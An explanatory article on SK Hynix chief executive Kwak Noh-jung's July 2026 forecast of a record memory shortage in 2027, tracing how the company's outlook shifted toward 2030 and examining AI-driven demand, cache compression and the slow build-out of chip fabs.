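# SK Hynix's July 2026 forecast of a record memory chip shortage in 2027

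## What did Kwak Noh-jung forecast, and which chips was he talking about?

On 10 July 2026 Kwak Noh-jung, chief executive of the South Korean memory chip maker SK Hynix, told Reuters that 2027 would be the worst year for memory supply in the industry's history. He also expected customers to want more memory than SK Hynix could make "even beyond 2030". The company's shares had begun trading on Nasdaq that day. SK Hynix is one of three companies that together earn more than 90% of the world's revenue from DRAM, the fast working memory of computers, phones and servers. It also leads the market for the stacked form of DRAM that feeds data to AI processors.

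*SK Hynix CEO sees worst memory shortage in 2027* (Yang and Li, 2026) quotes Kwak's reason for the forecast: "Our customer demand continues to go up, while our capacity has limitations." In a second interview, with Bloomberg, Kwak cited SK Hynix's own analysis and said customers were signing contracts for years ahead because "they believe that the shortage situation will last for longer" (Eastland, Lee and Bass, *Memory chip crunch to last beyond 2030, SK Hynix warns*). Neither interview contains a figure for the gap between demand and supply in 2027 or any other year.

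### Memory chips and the companies that make them

Almost everything SK Hynix sells is either DRAM or NAND. DRAM holds the data a processor is currently using. It is quick to read and write, but its data fades unless the chip refreshes it regularly, and is lost when the power is switched off. NAND flash keeps its data without power, so it is used for storage in phones and solid-state drives. In the first quarter of 2026, DRAM brought in 77% of SK Hynix's revenue and NAND 22%, according to the company's *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* (2026), the prospectus for its American listing.

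High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a type of DRAM made by stacking several chips and connecting them with vertical electrodes that run through microscopic holes in the silicon. The stack sits next to an AI processor and sends it far more data per second than ordinary DRAM can. Gartner, a market research firm whose figures SK hynix cited, put the price of a gigabyte of HBM in 2025 at more than five times that of ordinary DRAM. HBM also takes up more silicon per bit, and the two share factory capacity, so making more HBM for AI processors leaves less memory for laptops and phones.

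An AI server needs all of these at once: HBM beside the AI processors, ordinary server DRAM beside the central processors that organise the work, and drives full of NAND for storage. Kwak's forecast was for memory as a whole. Nothing in either interview limits it to HBM or leaves out NAND. The company does have more to show for DRAM, though. When its managers told analysts in October 2026 that output through 2029 was in effect already sold, they were speaking of DRAM and HBM, as 董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会：DRAM和HBM产能售罄至2029年*, reported. (HBM counts as DRAM in market statistics, but managers often mention the two separately.)

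All of these chips start on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. A chip factory is called a fab, and the usual measure of its size is the number of wafers it can process in a month. The work happens in a clean room, which keeps out dust and other contaminants and must be finished before equipment can be installed. Newer production processes fit more data on each wafer, so the industry also measures output in bits and calls the yearly change in bits made or sold "bit growth". Supply can therefore grow through more wafers or more bits per wafer. A new plant for advanced packaging, the later step in which a manufacturer stacks and connects finished chips to make HBM, does not increase either one.

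Few companies make memory chips on a large scale. The research firm IDC estimates that Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States took more than 90% of DRAM revenue in the first quarter of 2026, with SK Hynix taking 29%. SK Hynix named one other DRAM competitor in its prospectus, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) of China. NAND has five large makers, the same three plus Kioxia of Japan and Sandisk of the United States.

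SK Hynix is well ahead in HBM. IDC gave it 56% of revenue for the same quarter. Counterpoint Research gave it 58%, with 21% each for Samsung and Micron, according to Reuters' *SK Hynix to start US AI chip output in 2029* (2026). The lead goes back to 2013, when the company developed the first HBM chip with the American chip designer AMD and then kept investing in what was still a niche product (Fortune, 2026). It is now the main HBM supplier to Nvidia, the designer of AI processors, according to *SK Group chairman says wafer shortage to last until 2030* (Yang, Cherney and colleagues, 2026). Kwak therefore has an early view of what the largest buyers of AI memory plan to order, though this is the busiest part of the market.

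A forecast of shortage past 2030 is unusual because memory makers have swung between shortage and glut for decades, a pattern known as the memory cycle. When demand exceeds supply, prices rise and the makers invest in new capacity. New fabs take a long time to build, and sometimes they start up just as demand weakens. Prices then drop, and profits drop faster because much of a memory maker's cost is fixed. SK hynix listed this danger first among the risk factors in its prospectus. Its predecessor, Hyundai Electronics, had to restructure its debts from 2001 after worldwide oversupply brought down the price of DRAM, and its former creditors sold the last of their stake to SK Telecom only in 2012.

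Demand for memory chips was strong through the first half of 2022, but prices were falling by the third quarter, and in 2023 SK Hynix lost 9.1 trillion won, about $6 billion. In the first quarter of 2026 it earned 40.3 trillion won, nearly as much as in all of 2025. Nick Einhorn, director of research at Renaissance Capital, said in Morningstar's *Forget SpaceX—SK Hynix’s record US IPO tests the AI trade’s hottest corner* that "this is a very cyclical industry" and recalled that the company had negative gross margins in 2023, which means that its chips sold for less than they cost to make.

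### What the wording settles and what it leaves open

Many readers saw a shortened version of Kwak's forecast. Tom's Hardware's *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage* (2026) gives the shortage's duration as "until 2030" in its headline and opening paragraph, but a few lines later quotes Kwak as saying "even beyond 2030". "Until 2030" implies an end date, which some readers will take as December 2029 and others as December 2030, while Kwak's own phrase sets no end. The difference matters a good deal to a phone maker deciding whether to wait out the high prices or sign up for five years of supply.

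Other outlets kept Kwak's wording. Quartz (2026) included "beyond" in its quotation, and the Korean article *곽노정 "2027년 메모리 공급난 역대 최악"…美·日·동남아 팹 검토* (권, 2026) used "even after 2030" in both a subheading and the text. The shorter version may come from a March 2026 remark by the chairman of SK Group, the conglomerate that controls SK Hynix, about a shortage lasting until 2030. Tom's Hardware mentions that remark later in the same story.

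Kwak's choice of preposition is weak evidence of how long he expects the shortage to last, though. Bloomberg described the conversation as his first interview in English. In the first paragraph of its story, Bloomberg wrote of a shortage lasting "beyond 2030", but it later reported that the company's analysis pointed to a crunch that "may last until the next decade". Yang and Li paraphrased Kwak as forecasting excess demand "well into the next decade", which goes further than the words they quoted.

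Kwak's sentence on 2027 is about the whole industry, which he said would have "the worst year in the industry's history from the supply perspective". His sentence on 2030 is about SK Hynix, whose customers he expects to want more than "our supply capacity". If buyers prefer SK Hynix's HBM to Samsung's, SK Hynix could still be short of capacity in 2031 even when the world as a whole has enough memory. The headline on the Reuters story, with demand outstripping supply beyond 2030, left out this limit to SK Hynix. Eastland and colleagues did attribute an industry-wide version to Kwak, in which the shortages hurting makers of computers, cars and devices would probably last beyond 2030, but that is their paraphrase, and the words they quoted from him do not include the date.

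"From the supply perspective" is also ambiguous. Yang and Li took it to mean the worst shortage ever, with the widest gap between what customers want and what they can get. It could instead mean that supply will grow slowly in 2027 because little new capacity comes into use. One could test that second reading by counting wafers and bits, without knowing demand.

Even if Kwak meant the gap, he did not say how to measure it, and different measures may disagree. The most natural measure is unmet orders, the share of customers' requests that the makers cannot fill. On the October 2026 call, SK Hynix's managers said that customers wanted more than double what the company could supply, 董 reported, which would mean that more than half of their requests went unfilled. Outsiders cannot check this figure, and they cannot use it to rank 2027 against earlier shortages without the same figure for those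 years. Requests also tend to swell when chips are scarce, because buyers who fear running out ask for more than they need. SK Hynix acknowledged to investors that if customers are building up stocks, real demand may be lower than "current order trends suggest".

Prices are easier to follow, because research firms track both the contract price, which large buyers negotiate for a period, and the spot price, which buyers pay for immediate delivery. But "worst" could mean the fastest rise or the highest level, and the two measures may give different answers. Gartner expected the average price of ordinary DRAM in the second quarter of 2026 to be 198% higher than a year before, or about three times as high. For 2027 to be worse by rate of increase, prices would have to triple again. For it to be worse by level, prices would only have to stay where they were after a year of rises, since the 2027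 average would then be higher than the 2026 average. Price level is a poor way to compare shortages over the industry's whole history, however, because memory prices have generally fallen as technology improved, and a gigabyte cost far more decades ago than it will in any shortage now.

Stocks of unsold chips are another way to check the forecast, since companies report their inventories every quarter. But Il Sole 24 Ore (2025) reported that DRAM stocks had already dropped to extremely low levels by October 2025, and once stocks run out, a worse shortage can't reduce them further. The length of the shortage around 2027 could also be compared with that of earlier ones after it ends, given some rule for when a shortage starts and stops. That would test the forecast about 2030, though, because length doesn't measure how severe a shortage is in a single year.

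Kwak was probably talking about the gap between orders and deliveries, which outsiders mostly can't check, although they can check prices, inventories and supply growth.

### How the end date moved from 2027 to 2030

Nine months before the Reuters interview, SK Hynix's forecast covered a shorter period and fewer chips. On 29 October 2025, on the analyst call after its third-quarter results, the company forecast that HBM supply would stay tight through 2027, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix* (2025). HBM had been sold out since 2023. Ordinary DRAM and NAND were also "virtually sold out", but only through 2026, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand* (2025).

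The managers had already argued that the boom would be long, because the growth of DRAM supply would have to slow as HBM took up more of the industry's production. They also said this boom differed from the one in 2017 and 2018 because demand now came from a much broader range of uses.

The 2030 date came from Chey Tae-won, the chairman of SK Group, in March 2026. He told reporters at Nvidia's GTC conference in San Jose that AI needs a lot of HBM, that HBM uses a lot of wafers, and that adding wafer capacity takes "at least four to five years". Yang and colleagues reported that the shortage could therefore continue until 2030, with wafers more than 20% short. Four to five years from March 2026 is between spring 2030 and spring 2031, so the date looks very much like construction time counted from when he spoke. Chey did not estimate when AI companies would have bought enough memory, and his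 reasoning would give the same date whether their demand doubled or levelled off, as long as it exceeded what existing fabs could make.

Reports differed on when the shortage would end. Reuters quoted Chey as saying it would last "until 2030". The Korea Times (2026) quoted him as expecting an industry-wide shortfall of over 20% "through 2030". According to Free Malaysia Today's *SK Hynix says memory chip crunch to persist until 2030* (2026), the leading makers were unlikely to meet demand "till around 2030".

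Chey's figure of more than 20% covers the whole industry, and Kwak gave no such figure in July. But Chey applied it to every year to 2030 without singling out 2027, whereas Kwak forecast that 2027 would be the worst year and gave no end date. SK hynix was more guarded in the prospectus it had filed four days before the interview, as one might expect in a legal document. It wrote that demand had exceeded supply "in recent quarters", and cautioned about the market forecasts it cited, noting that forecasts are "particularly likely to be inaccurate, especially over long periods of time".

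When it reported second-quarter results at the end of July, SK Hynix dismissed talk of a "memory peak-out", the idea that the boom was already past its peak. It expected cloud companies to keep investing heavily in AI beyond 2027, according to Money Today (2026).

A date returned on 27 August in West Lafayette, Indiana, where SK Hynix was breaking ground for a packaging plant that will assemble HBM from wafers made in Korea. A reporter asked Kwak how long the shortage would last. Kwak answered that nobody could know exactly, and then named the end of 2030, according to 赵, in *海力士CEO：存储短缺将持续到2030年底，之后需求也无需担心*. 황 (2026), in *곽노정 "메모리 공급 부족 2030년까지⋯美 추가 투자도 열려 있어*, has the same date in a Korean quotation. Reuters reported it too, and Lee (2026), in *There Are No Signs of a Memory Downturn*, quoted Kwak as expecting the shortage to continue "through 2030". (Korean has a single particle, *kkaji*,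 where English must choose between "until" and "through", which may explain some of the muddle in translated headlines.)

Seong (2026), in *Kwak No-jeong*, wrote instead that Kwak expected the shortage to continue but did not specify a precise timeframe. Perhaps Seong gave more weight to the first half of Kwak's answer and the other reporters to the second. Four accounts support the date and only Seong's differs, which is good enough support for it. But the date should be reported with Kwak's admission that nobody knows, which both Reuters and Lee left out.

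Kwak was not concerned about the years after 2030, Reuters reported, though according to Seong he also thought market conditions that far ahead were hard to predict. He argued that the next downturn would be mild. In the past, he said, memory was purely a commodity. Each maker raised output for the same market, and none could judge demand well. With HBM, customer and supplier work together from the early stages of development, so the supplier learns sooner what the customer will need. A downturn would then mean slower growth or flat demand, rather than the collapse that earlier ones brought.

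That argument is about how deep the next downturn will be and doesn't help predict when the shortage will end. It also applies to only part of what the company makes. The Asia Business Daily reported that HBM made up around a fifth of SK Hynix's DRAM shipments in October 2025. Much of the rest is still standard memory that customers can buy from rivals, though Kwak expects customised products to take a growing share.

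SK Hynix added 2030 to its official outlook with its third-quarter results on 28 October 2026, saying that demand would exceed supply through that year. Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026) gives the two reasons from the company's press release, that leading-edge production processes are technically difficult and that new fabs take a long time to build. Nam (2026), in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*, reported the same horizon. The headline of Ganglani (2026), *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, again differs from the story, which says the shortage "could persist through 2030". The headline makes the shortage sound both shorter and more certain.

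Over those twelve months, the company's forecasts widened from HBM to memory in general, and their end date moved three years later. Most of that change had happened by March, and the end date stayed at roughly 2030 after that. This counts a little in the company's favour, since a seller who only wanted to keep buyers anxious could have kept moving the date later.

SK Hynix's chief executive said "even beyond 2030" to two news agencies in July, around the day of a share sale. That went further than earlier statements, and in August and October the company went back to naming a date. The change isn't necessarily a retreat, because a shortage that lasts through 2030 may well continue afterwards, and the July sentence was about SK Hynix's own capacity while the later ones were about the market. Still, the end of 2030 is a better guide to the company's settled view than "beyond".

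In October 2025, SK Hynix was willing to predict tight HBM supply only as far ahead as 2027. By July 2026, it was forecasting that 2027 would be the worst year of the shortage for the whole industry. The explanation has hardly changed since March. It is that the industry can add capacity only slowly, and it assumes that AI companies will keep wanting more memory.

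## Why does AI need so much memory?

A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For every token, the AI processor has to read the model's weights (the numbers fixed in training) from memory and do a little arithmetic with them. The reading takes much longer than the arithmetic, so the processor spends most of its time waiting for data.

In *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, Singh (2026) calculated the mismatch between arithmetic speed and memory speed for Nvidia's H100, an older AI processor. A two-byte weight is used in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, which is about one operation per byte read. The H100 can do about 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from its HBM. With a single user, it therefore runs at about 0.3% of its full speed, and faster arithmetic would hardly help.

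Operators partly avoid this by serving many users at once, because reading the weights once can produce a token for each user. But each conversation also has its own store, called the key-value cache, which users can't share unless their text begins the same way.

### The key-value cache

To write the next token, a model uses the user's question, any attached documents and its own answer so far. Each layer of the model produces two lists of numbers for every earlier token, called a key and a value. The model uses the key to calculate how relevant that token is to the next one, and the value to take in what the token contributes. Recomputing these lists for every new token would be very slow, so the processor keeps them in a cache in memory. The cache grows with each token, and in the standard design the processor reads all of it to write the next one.

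The cache takes up this much memory for each token:

2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

The 2 stands for the key and the value. Heads are units within a layer that process the earlier text separately, and the head size is the length of each list. With 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head size of 128 and 2 bytes per number, each token needs 327,680 bytes, or 320 KiB. A context of 131,072 tokens, about as long as a novel, needs 40 GiB, or about 43 GB in the decimal units that chip makers use.

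This illustration uses the dimensions of Llama 3 70B, an open model that Meta released in 2024. Newer designs need far less memory. Llama's cache is itself small compared with those of older models, because its attention heads share keys and values in groups of eight. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) puts the cache of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, at 618 GB for the same length of text, although GPT-3 couldn't handle that much.

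The weights of Llama 3 70B take up another 140 GB at two bytes each. An H100 has 80 GB of HBM, which isn't enough for the weights alone. Nvidia's B200 has 192 GB, so the weights and one novel-length conversation would nearly fill it. Nvidia announced its next two generations, Blackwell Ultra and Rubin, with 288 GB each, enough for the weights and three such conversations. In practice operators split a model across several processors and often store the weights in fewer bytes, but they still have to trade off model size, number of users and conversation length.

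The cache also adds to the time spent reading memory. Singh calculated that when this model serves 32 users at once, reading their caches takes longer than reading the weights if each conversation is longer than about 13,400 tokens.

Many conversations are now longer than that, because models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. 卜's *AI推理如何创造新的内存需求* cites Nvidia figures showing that the average output per question has grown more than fivefold a year since late 2024, to between 30,000 and 40,000 tokens. In the standard design, an answer five times as long needs about 25 times as much cache reading, because the model writes five times as many tokens and, for each one, reads a cache that is on average five times as long.

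### From HBM to server memory and drives

When HBM fills up, the operator can delete a conversation's cache and rebuild it if the user comes back, or move it to cheaper memory. For a 128,000-token conversation on a B200, Singh put rebuilding the cache at 25 seconds and fetching a saved copy over a standard server connection at 0.66 seconds. But that connection is 125 times slower than the B200's HBM, which is too slow for the processor to use the cache from cheaper memory while writing a reply. The operator can therefore move only the conversations that are waiting for the user.

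Demand spreads to server DRAM and solid-state drives as AI systems move caches onto them. In March 2025 Nvidia released Dynamo, software that moves less-used caches to the central processor's memory and to drives. It followed in January 2026 with a storage system that reportedly holds about 9,600 terabytes per rack, enough for more than 220,000 of the 40 GiB caches in the example.

SK Hynix has made this part of its case for NAND. On the October 2026 call, its managers said caches were growing too large and too expensive to keep entirely in HBM and DRAM, according to *SK하이닉스 "KV 캐시 급증…낸드에 새로운 수요 기회* (권, 2026). Some AI systems already move caches to drives, and the company expects many servers to share large pools of them. It is developing software that chooses whether to keep each cache in HBM, DRAM or a drive, based on how likely the cache is to be used again and the cost of keeping it.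 *SK Hynix looks beyond HBM as inference workloads diversify* (Wang, 2026) described the same change of strategy a month earlier, as some AI services came to need quick answers and others large capacity.

AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps using other software, also add to memory demand through the central processor, which runs that software and passes the results back to the AI processor. TrendForce, a market research firm, reportedly expects the ratio of work between central and AI processors to move from 1:4 or 1:8 to about 1:1. Nvidia's Vera central processor, designed for agents, supports up to 1.5 terabytes of low-power DRAM, three times as much as its predecessor.

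By June 2026, TrendForce had found that Nvidia was halving the low-power DRAM on the module that combines Vera with Rubin, because suppliers' early production plans for 2027 did not allocate it enough. TrendForce said this did not mean that Nvidia needed less memory overall. The cut is one of the more convincing signs of a shortage in 2027, since it comes from a customer's design and not a supplier's forecast. It also shows that a large customer can redesign a product to use less memory when it has to.

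SK Hynix's results also show demand spreading beyond HBM. In October 2025 the company said AI customers were moving some of their work to general-purpose servers, and that its shipments of server memory modules above 128 GB had more than doubled in a quarter, The Korea Times reported. A year later, ordinary server DRAM was the main source of growth in the company's record third quarter, according to Evertiq.

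SK Hynix expects self-driving cars and robots to add to memory demand in the later years of its forecast. It named both as new sources of demand in October 2025. In October 2026 it described them as the longer-term driver, after AI for businesses and consumers, Evertiq reported. The company has not said how much memory it expects them to use or when, so they add little to the case for a shortage in 2027, and it is unclear how much the case for 2030 depends on them.

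### How much the cloud companies are spending

Much of the money for AI memory comes from hyperscalers, the companies that run very large cloud data centres. Bank of America estimated in July 2026 that their worldwide capital expenditure would rise from about $851 billion in 2026 to about $1.15 trillion in 2027, Yang and Li reported. That is a 35% rise.

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the late October guidance from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft and gets $720 billion to $740 billion in planned spending for 2026, compared with at least $640 billion in January. This is consistent with the bank's higher figure, since it covers only four companies. In the third quarter, the four companies spent more than $210 billion, 84% more than a year before.

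None of the four companies has published a spending total for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Google expects its spending to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a combined trillion dollars. Google also reported $924 billion in future purchase commitments, which include computing equipment and energy. Some investors fear these plans will change, partly because Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more cash in the third quarter than their businesses brought in.

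Capital expenditure is only a rough guide to demand for memory. About 35% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure in the quarter went on data centres, and the rest went on servers and networking equipment, of which memory is only one part. Budgets have also grown partly because the shortage has raised memory prices. If ordinary DRAM costs three times as much as a year earlier, as Gartner estimated for the second quarter, a company has to spend more to buy the same number of bits. It would be circular to use that part of the growth as evidence that demand will keep prices high.

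### What OpenAI asked for

In October 2025, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK Hynix for memory for Stargate, its $500 billion data centre project with Oracle and SoftBank. According to The Korea Times, SK Hynix said that OpenAI had requested more than twice the world's production capacity for HBM, measured in wafers. DIGITIMES reported that both chip makers confirmed a figure of up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month.

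SK Hynix's comparison makes the request look more extreme than it was. The company compared the request with capacity in 2025, but the 900,000 wafers were for 2029, according to Kim Yong-beom, a South Korean presidential adviser cited by Contrary Research. The request was also for DRAM wafers, which the makers could turn into HBM or ordinary memory. Analysts put it at roughly 40% of the world's DRAM supply, which is still a very large share for one customer. By Contrary Research's estimates, it is also about 70% of the combined capacity of Samsung and SK Hynix in February 2026.

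But OpenAI had not placed an order. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Locked Up 40% of Global RAM With No Obligation to Buy* points out that neither letter committed OpenAI to buy chips or either supplier to deliver them. SK Hynix has since signed long-term agreements with 14 large customers, but Evertiq's report doesn't name them, so it isn't clear whether OpenAI's letter became a contract or, if it did, how many wafers it covers. The request for 900,000 wafers a month reflects what OpenAI hoped to build by 2029, and adding it to a demand forecast would be a mistake, particularly as OpenAI also rents computing power from cloud companies whose own memory orders may already cover some of the same need.

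### Could better software end the shortage?

If the cache takes up so much memory, shrinking it should reduce the number of chips AI companies need. Investors have taken this possibility seriously. In March 2026 Google published TurboQuant, an algorithm that compresses the cache. Within hours, Micron's shares were down 3% and Sandisk's 5.7%, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new compression algorithm cut memory stocks within hours of publication* (2026).

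One way to compress a cache is to store each number in fewer bits. Singh compared several published methods on the Llama model. Going from 16 bits to 3 makes the cache 5.3 times smaller, and going to 2 makes it 8 times smaller. Using 8 bits doesn't reduce quality and using 4 reduces it very little, but 2 bits work only with careful methods. Other methods delete the tokens that seem least important, which can shrink the cache to a quarter of its size, but the model may fail if the answer was in the deleted tokens.

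A smaller cache speeds up the processor by less than these ratios suggest, because the processor still has to read the weights. Singh calculates that a cache 8 times smaller makes a single 128,000-token conversation at most 1.25 times faster, but could make 32 such conversations at once up to 4.8 times faster, because the caches then account for most of the data read.

The Chinese company DeepSeek has saved much more memory by changing the model itself, so that it stores a compressed summary of the text and several layers share it. For a context of a million tokens, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) puts the cache at about 2% of the size it would be in a common design with the same number and size of heads as the example above. In September, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reported a main cache of 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of the previous Flash model's. The copies of the cache kept in server memory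 or on drives are about an eighth of their former size. The new model is larger than the old one and performs better.

| Model | Cache per token (bytes) | Cache for 131,072 tokens | Source of the cache data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | about 4.7 million | 618 GB | Patel and Singh |
| Llama 3 70B | 327,680 | 43 GB | Singh |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69,120 | 9.1 GB | Singh |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 890 | 0.12 GB | *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* |

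(The last row leaves out a small cache of recent text, which stays the same size however long the conversation gets.)

These savings don't apply to the weights. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters in its main network. Even at half a byte each, they would take up 276 GB, as much as the caches of more than 2,300 novel-length conversations. The model uses only 16 billion parameters to write each token, but the operator has to keep the others in memory because the model may use them for the next token.

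Compression also affects each kind of memory differently. HBM comes attached to the AI processor, so a company that buys a Rubin chip gets 288 GB whether its models need it or not. A smaller cache reduces demand for HBM only if companies buy fewer processors or if Nvidia and its rivals design new ones with less memory. Operators have more choice over how much DRAM and how many drives to put in a server. Better compression may therefore reduce demand for server DRAM and NAND more than demand for HBM, which weakens SK Hynix's argument that caches create new demand for NAND.

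The memory industry usually replies that cheaper AI will be used more. After TurboQuant, experts told Financial News (2026) that AI use was growing faster than the memory needed per model was shrinking, and some thought the algorithm might raise total demand. DeepSeek also expects its lower costs to lead to wider use of agents. When its September model pushed down SK Hynix's and Samsung's shares, the fund manager Ha Seok-keun said that new models from Meta and OpenAI would matter more because they would increase actual use (Taipei Times, *DeepSeek tests South Korean memory makers’ stocks with demand doubts*, 2026). SK Hynix said on its October call that agents and longer contexts were making caches grow quickly.

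Past experience gives this reply some support. The cache per token fell more than 5,000-fold between the first and last models in the table, which are six years apart, and memory still became scarce. But AI use started from a very small base and would probably have grown a great deal without any memory savings, so it is hard to know how much of the growth came from lower costs, or whether the next saving will have the same effect.

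The two sides disagree about whether token use will grow faster than memory use per token falls. If a new design needs a quarter of the memory per token, total demand falls unless token use at least quadruples. At the rate Nvidia gives for growth in tokens per question, longer answers alone would offset the savings in about ten months. However, Nvidia has a commercial interest because it sells the processors, and the past growth rate may not last. Also, not every developer will adopt DeepSeek's design.

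The most direct evidence would be figures from large operators on how many tokens they process and how much memory they have installed. If the number of tokens grows faster than memory per token falls, the industry's reply is right. Memory chip sales can't settle the question during a shortage, because makers sell everything they produce however far demand exceeds supply. A fall in demand would show up earlier in spot prices, in customers asking to take less than they had agreed to buy, or in new AI processors with less HBM. On the October call, about seven weeks after DeepSeek's release, SK Hynix said customers were still requesting more than double what it could supply. But seven weeks is too short for data centre operators to redesign their systems and change their orders.

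## Why can factories not catch up, and why would 2027 be the worst year?

Chey estimates that new wafer capacity takes at least four to five years to add, which makes a shortage until 2030 plausible. If memory makers could add capacity within a few months, even very fast growth in demand would cause only a brief shortage. But several steps have to happen one after another, and extra money speeds up only some of them.

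### From an empty site to a finished chip

A fab needs a large site, a lot of electricity and very pure water. When reporters asked Chey about building more in the United States, he said a plant abroad also needs the right construction conditions and enough engineers, so the company could not easily add one on demand, Yang and colleagues reported. Micron described similar constraints to investors in June 2026, including construction lead times, permits and a shortage of skilled workers, according to a call summary on Moomoo.

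Building the clean room alone can take two years. SK Hynix spent that long on its M15X fab in Cheongju before the first machines arrived in October 2025. Asia Business Daily's *HBM Supply Shortage to Continue Through 2027* (2025) reports that the company expected the fab to add to HBM output from 2026. This schedule is much faster than Chey's four to five years, probably because SK Hynix already made chips in Cheongju. On a new site, the company must first get land, permits, and power and water connections.

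Chipmakers order their machines long before the building is ready, and TrendForce's *AI Wave & DRAM Deficits* (2026) lists long equipment lead times among the reasons supply is growing more slowly than demand. MarketBeat (2025) reported that in December 2025 Micron was speeding up its equipment orders and had brought forward the first wafers from its new Idaho fab to mid-2027, a year and a half later. After delivery, engineers have to install each machine and run trial wafers until enough of the chips work.

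Even a working fab needs several months to take a wafer through hundreds of steps, and HBM then needs stacking and testing. TrendForce's *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027 as DRAM Supply Remains Tight* (2026), which allows for this delay, forecasts that new DRAM fabs will increase production meaningfully only in the second half of 2027 and add substantial output only in 2028.

Until then, makers have to get more out of the fabs they have. In 2026 they raised output from existing lines, moved to newer processes sooner and switched lines between products less often, according to TrendForce. Micron described much the same approach in December 2025. These measures are faster than building a fab, but a maker can't keep repeating them, because a line that already runs without interruption, for example, has no idle time left to use.

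### Smaller gains from each new process

For most of the industry's history, makers increased output mainly by fitting more bits on each wafer, but this has become harder. A DRAM cell stores a bit as electric charge in a capacitor, and a smaller cell still has to hold enough charge for the chip to read it reliably. Makers therefore build taller and thinner capacitors, which takes more steps and machines. Micron told investors in June that moving to new processes now brings slower bit growth. Wang (2026) reported in *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years* that the two companies also blamed increasingly complex manufacturing for the slow arrival of new capacity.

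The makers have a motive to stress these difficulties, but Micron's *Fiscal Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) announced that its newest DRAM process had reached mature yields 50% faster than the one before. (The yield is the share of chips that work.) Even if a new process adds fewer bits than it once did, Micron at least can bring it into full use sooner.

HBM has a yield problem of its own, because one faulty chip or connection can ruin a whole stack. Suppose each chip has a 99% chance of going in correctly. A stack of 12 then works 89% of the time (0.99¹²), and a stack of 16 works 85% of the time. If the chance per chip is 97%, the figures fall to 69% and 61%. Small improvements in stacking therefore save many wafers, and taller stacks waste more.

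Nvidia has to design its processors around the limited supply of HBM. Putting more layers in each stack gives each processor more memory but leaves enough HBM for fewer processors. TrendForce (2026) expects the final design of Nvidia's upcoming Rubin Ultra processor to depend partly on how many wafers memory makers set aside for HBM.

### How much ordinary memory HBM displaces

HBM needs more wafer area per bit than ordinary DRAM, partly because of stacking losses and the room each chip needs for its vertical connections. The industry calls this difference the trade ratio. Sumit Sadana, an executive vice president at Micron, put it at 3 to 1 in August 2026 for HBM3E, the generation before the current HBM4. Making 100 bits of HBM3E therefore means giving up about 300 bits of ordinary DRAM. Sadana expected the ratio to approach 4 to 1 with HBM4E, the next generation, according to TrendForce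 News' *Micron Flags HBM4E as Start of Custom HBM Era* (2026).

Suppose an industry has enough wafers to produce 100 units of ordinary DRAM, and a unit of HBM uses three times as many wafers as a unit of ordinary DRAM. If makers move a quarter of the wafers to HBM, they produce 75 units of ordinary DRAM and about 8 of HBM (25 divided by 3). Total output falls 17%, to 83 units, although every fab is as busy as before. If the ratio is 4 to 1, output falls 19%.

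Moving a quarter of the wafers cuts the supply of ordinary DRAM by 25%, a larger drop than in total supply. Some buyers lose far more than others. If server makers had been buying 50 of the 100 units and still get all 50, phone and laptop makers are left with 25, half of what they used to get.

Smaller buyers describe cuts of this size or worse. The chief executive of Apacer, a Taiwanese company that assembles purchased DRAM chips into memory modules, warned that supply to module makers could drop by more than 70% in 2027 (Uko, 2026, *DRAM chip supply to module makers could drop by more than 70%*). In October, industry sources expected DRAM supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30% to 50% for two to three quarters (Han, 2026, *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*). That forecast probably describes only the supply left for buyers without long-term agreements, since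 TrendForce expects total output to grow by 24% in 2027.

The trade ratio explains only a small part of such cuts in 2027. TrendForce expects HBM shipments to grow by 50% to 60% in bits that year. If HBM starts at a tenth of all DRAM bits, as assumed in the example, and total bits grow by 24%, ordinary DRAM still grows by about 21%. If HBM starts at a fifth, ordinary DRAM grows by about 16%. Module makers could therefore lose 70% of their supply only if other customers took much more than before. Those customers are mainly the companies that build and run servers, so the shortage for phones and laptops in 2027 would come mostly from demand for ordinary server memory.

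Makers moved wafers to HBM because it earned them more revenue and profit per wafer, according to Naji, an analyst at William Blair. That incentive has since weakened. 鲍's *美光电话会* reported that Micron said on its September 2026 call that much higher HBM prices for 2027 had narrowed the gap in gross margin between HBM and ordinary DRAM, which implies that ordinary DRAM had the better margin. If ordinary DRAM keeps that advantage, makers have a reason to move some wafers back, and each one would yield three times as many bits as it does now. TrendForce nevertheless expected in July that HBM would take a larger share of wafers in 2027. The makers have already agreed to supply much of that HBM, and they would not want to let down Nvidia.

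### The investment cuts after 2023

Memory makers entered the boom with too few clean rooms because the severe downturn before it had led them to cut investment. Few boards would approve a new fab after losses like SK Hynix's in 2023. Fortune (2026) describes such investment cuts as a regular part of the memory cycle.

Chey's estimate implies that a fab started on a new site in 2023 would have produced its first wafers in 2027 or 2028. The projects that chipmakers postponed in the downturn are therefore missing at about the time when Kwak expects the worst shortage. This is probably the simplest explanation of why 2027 would be the worst year, though Kwak did not give it.

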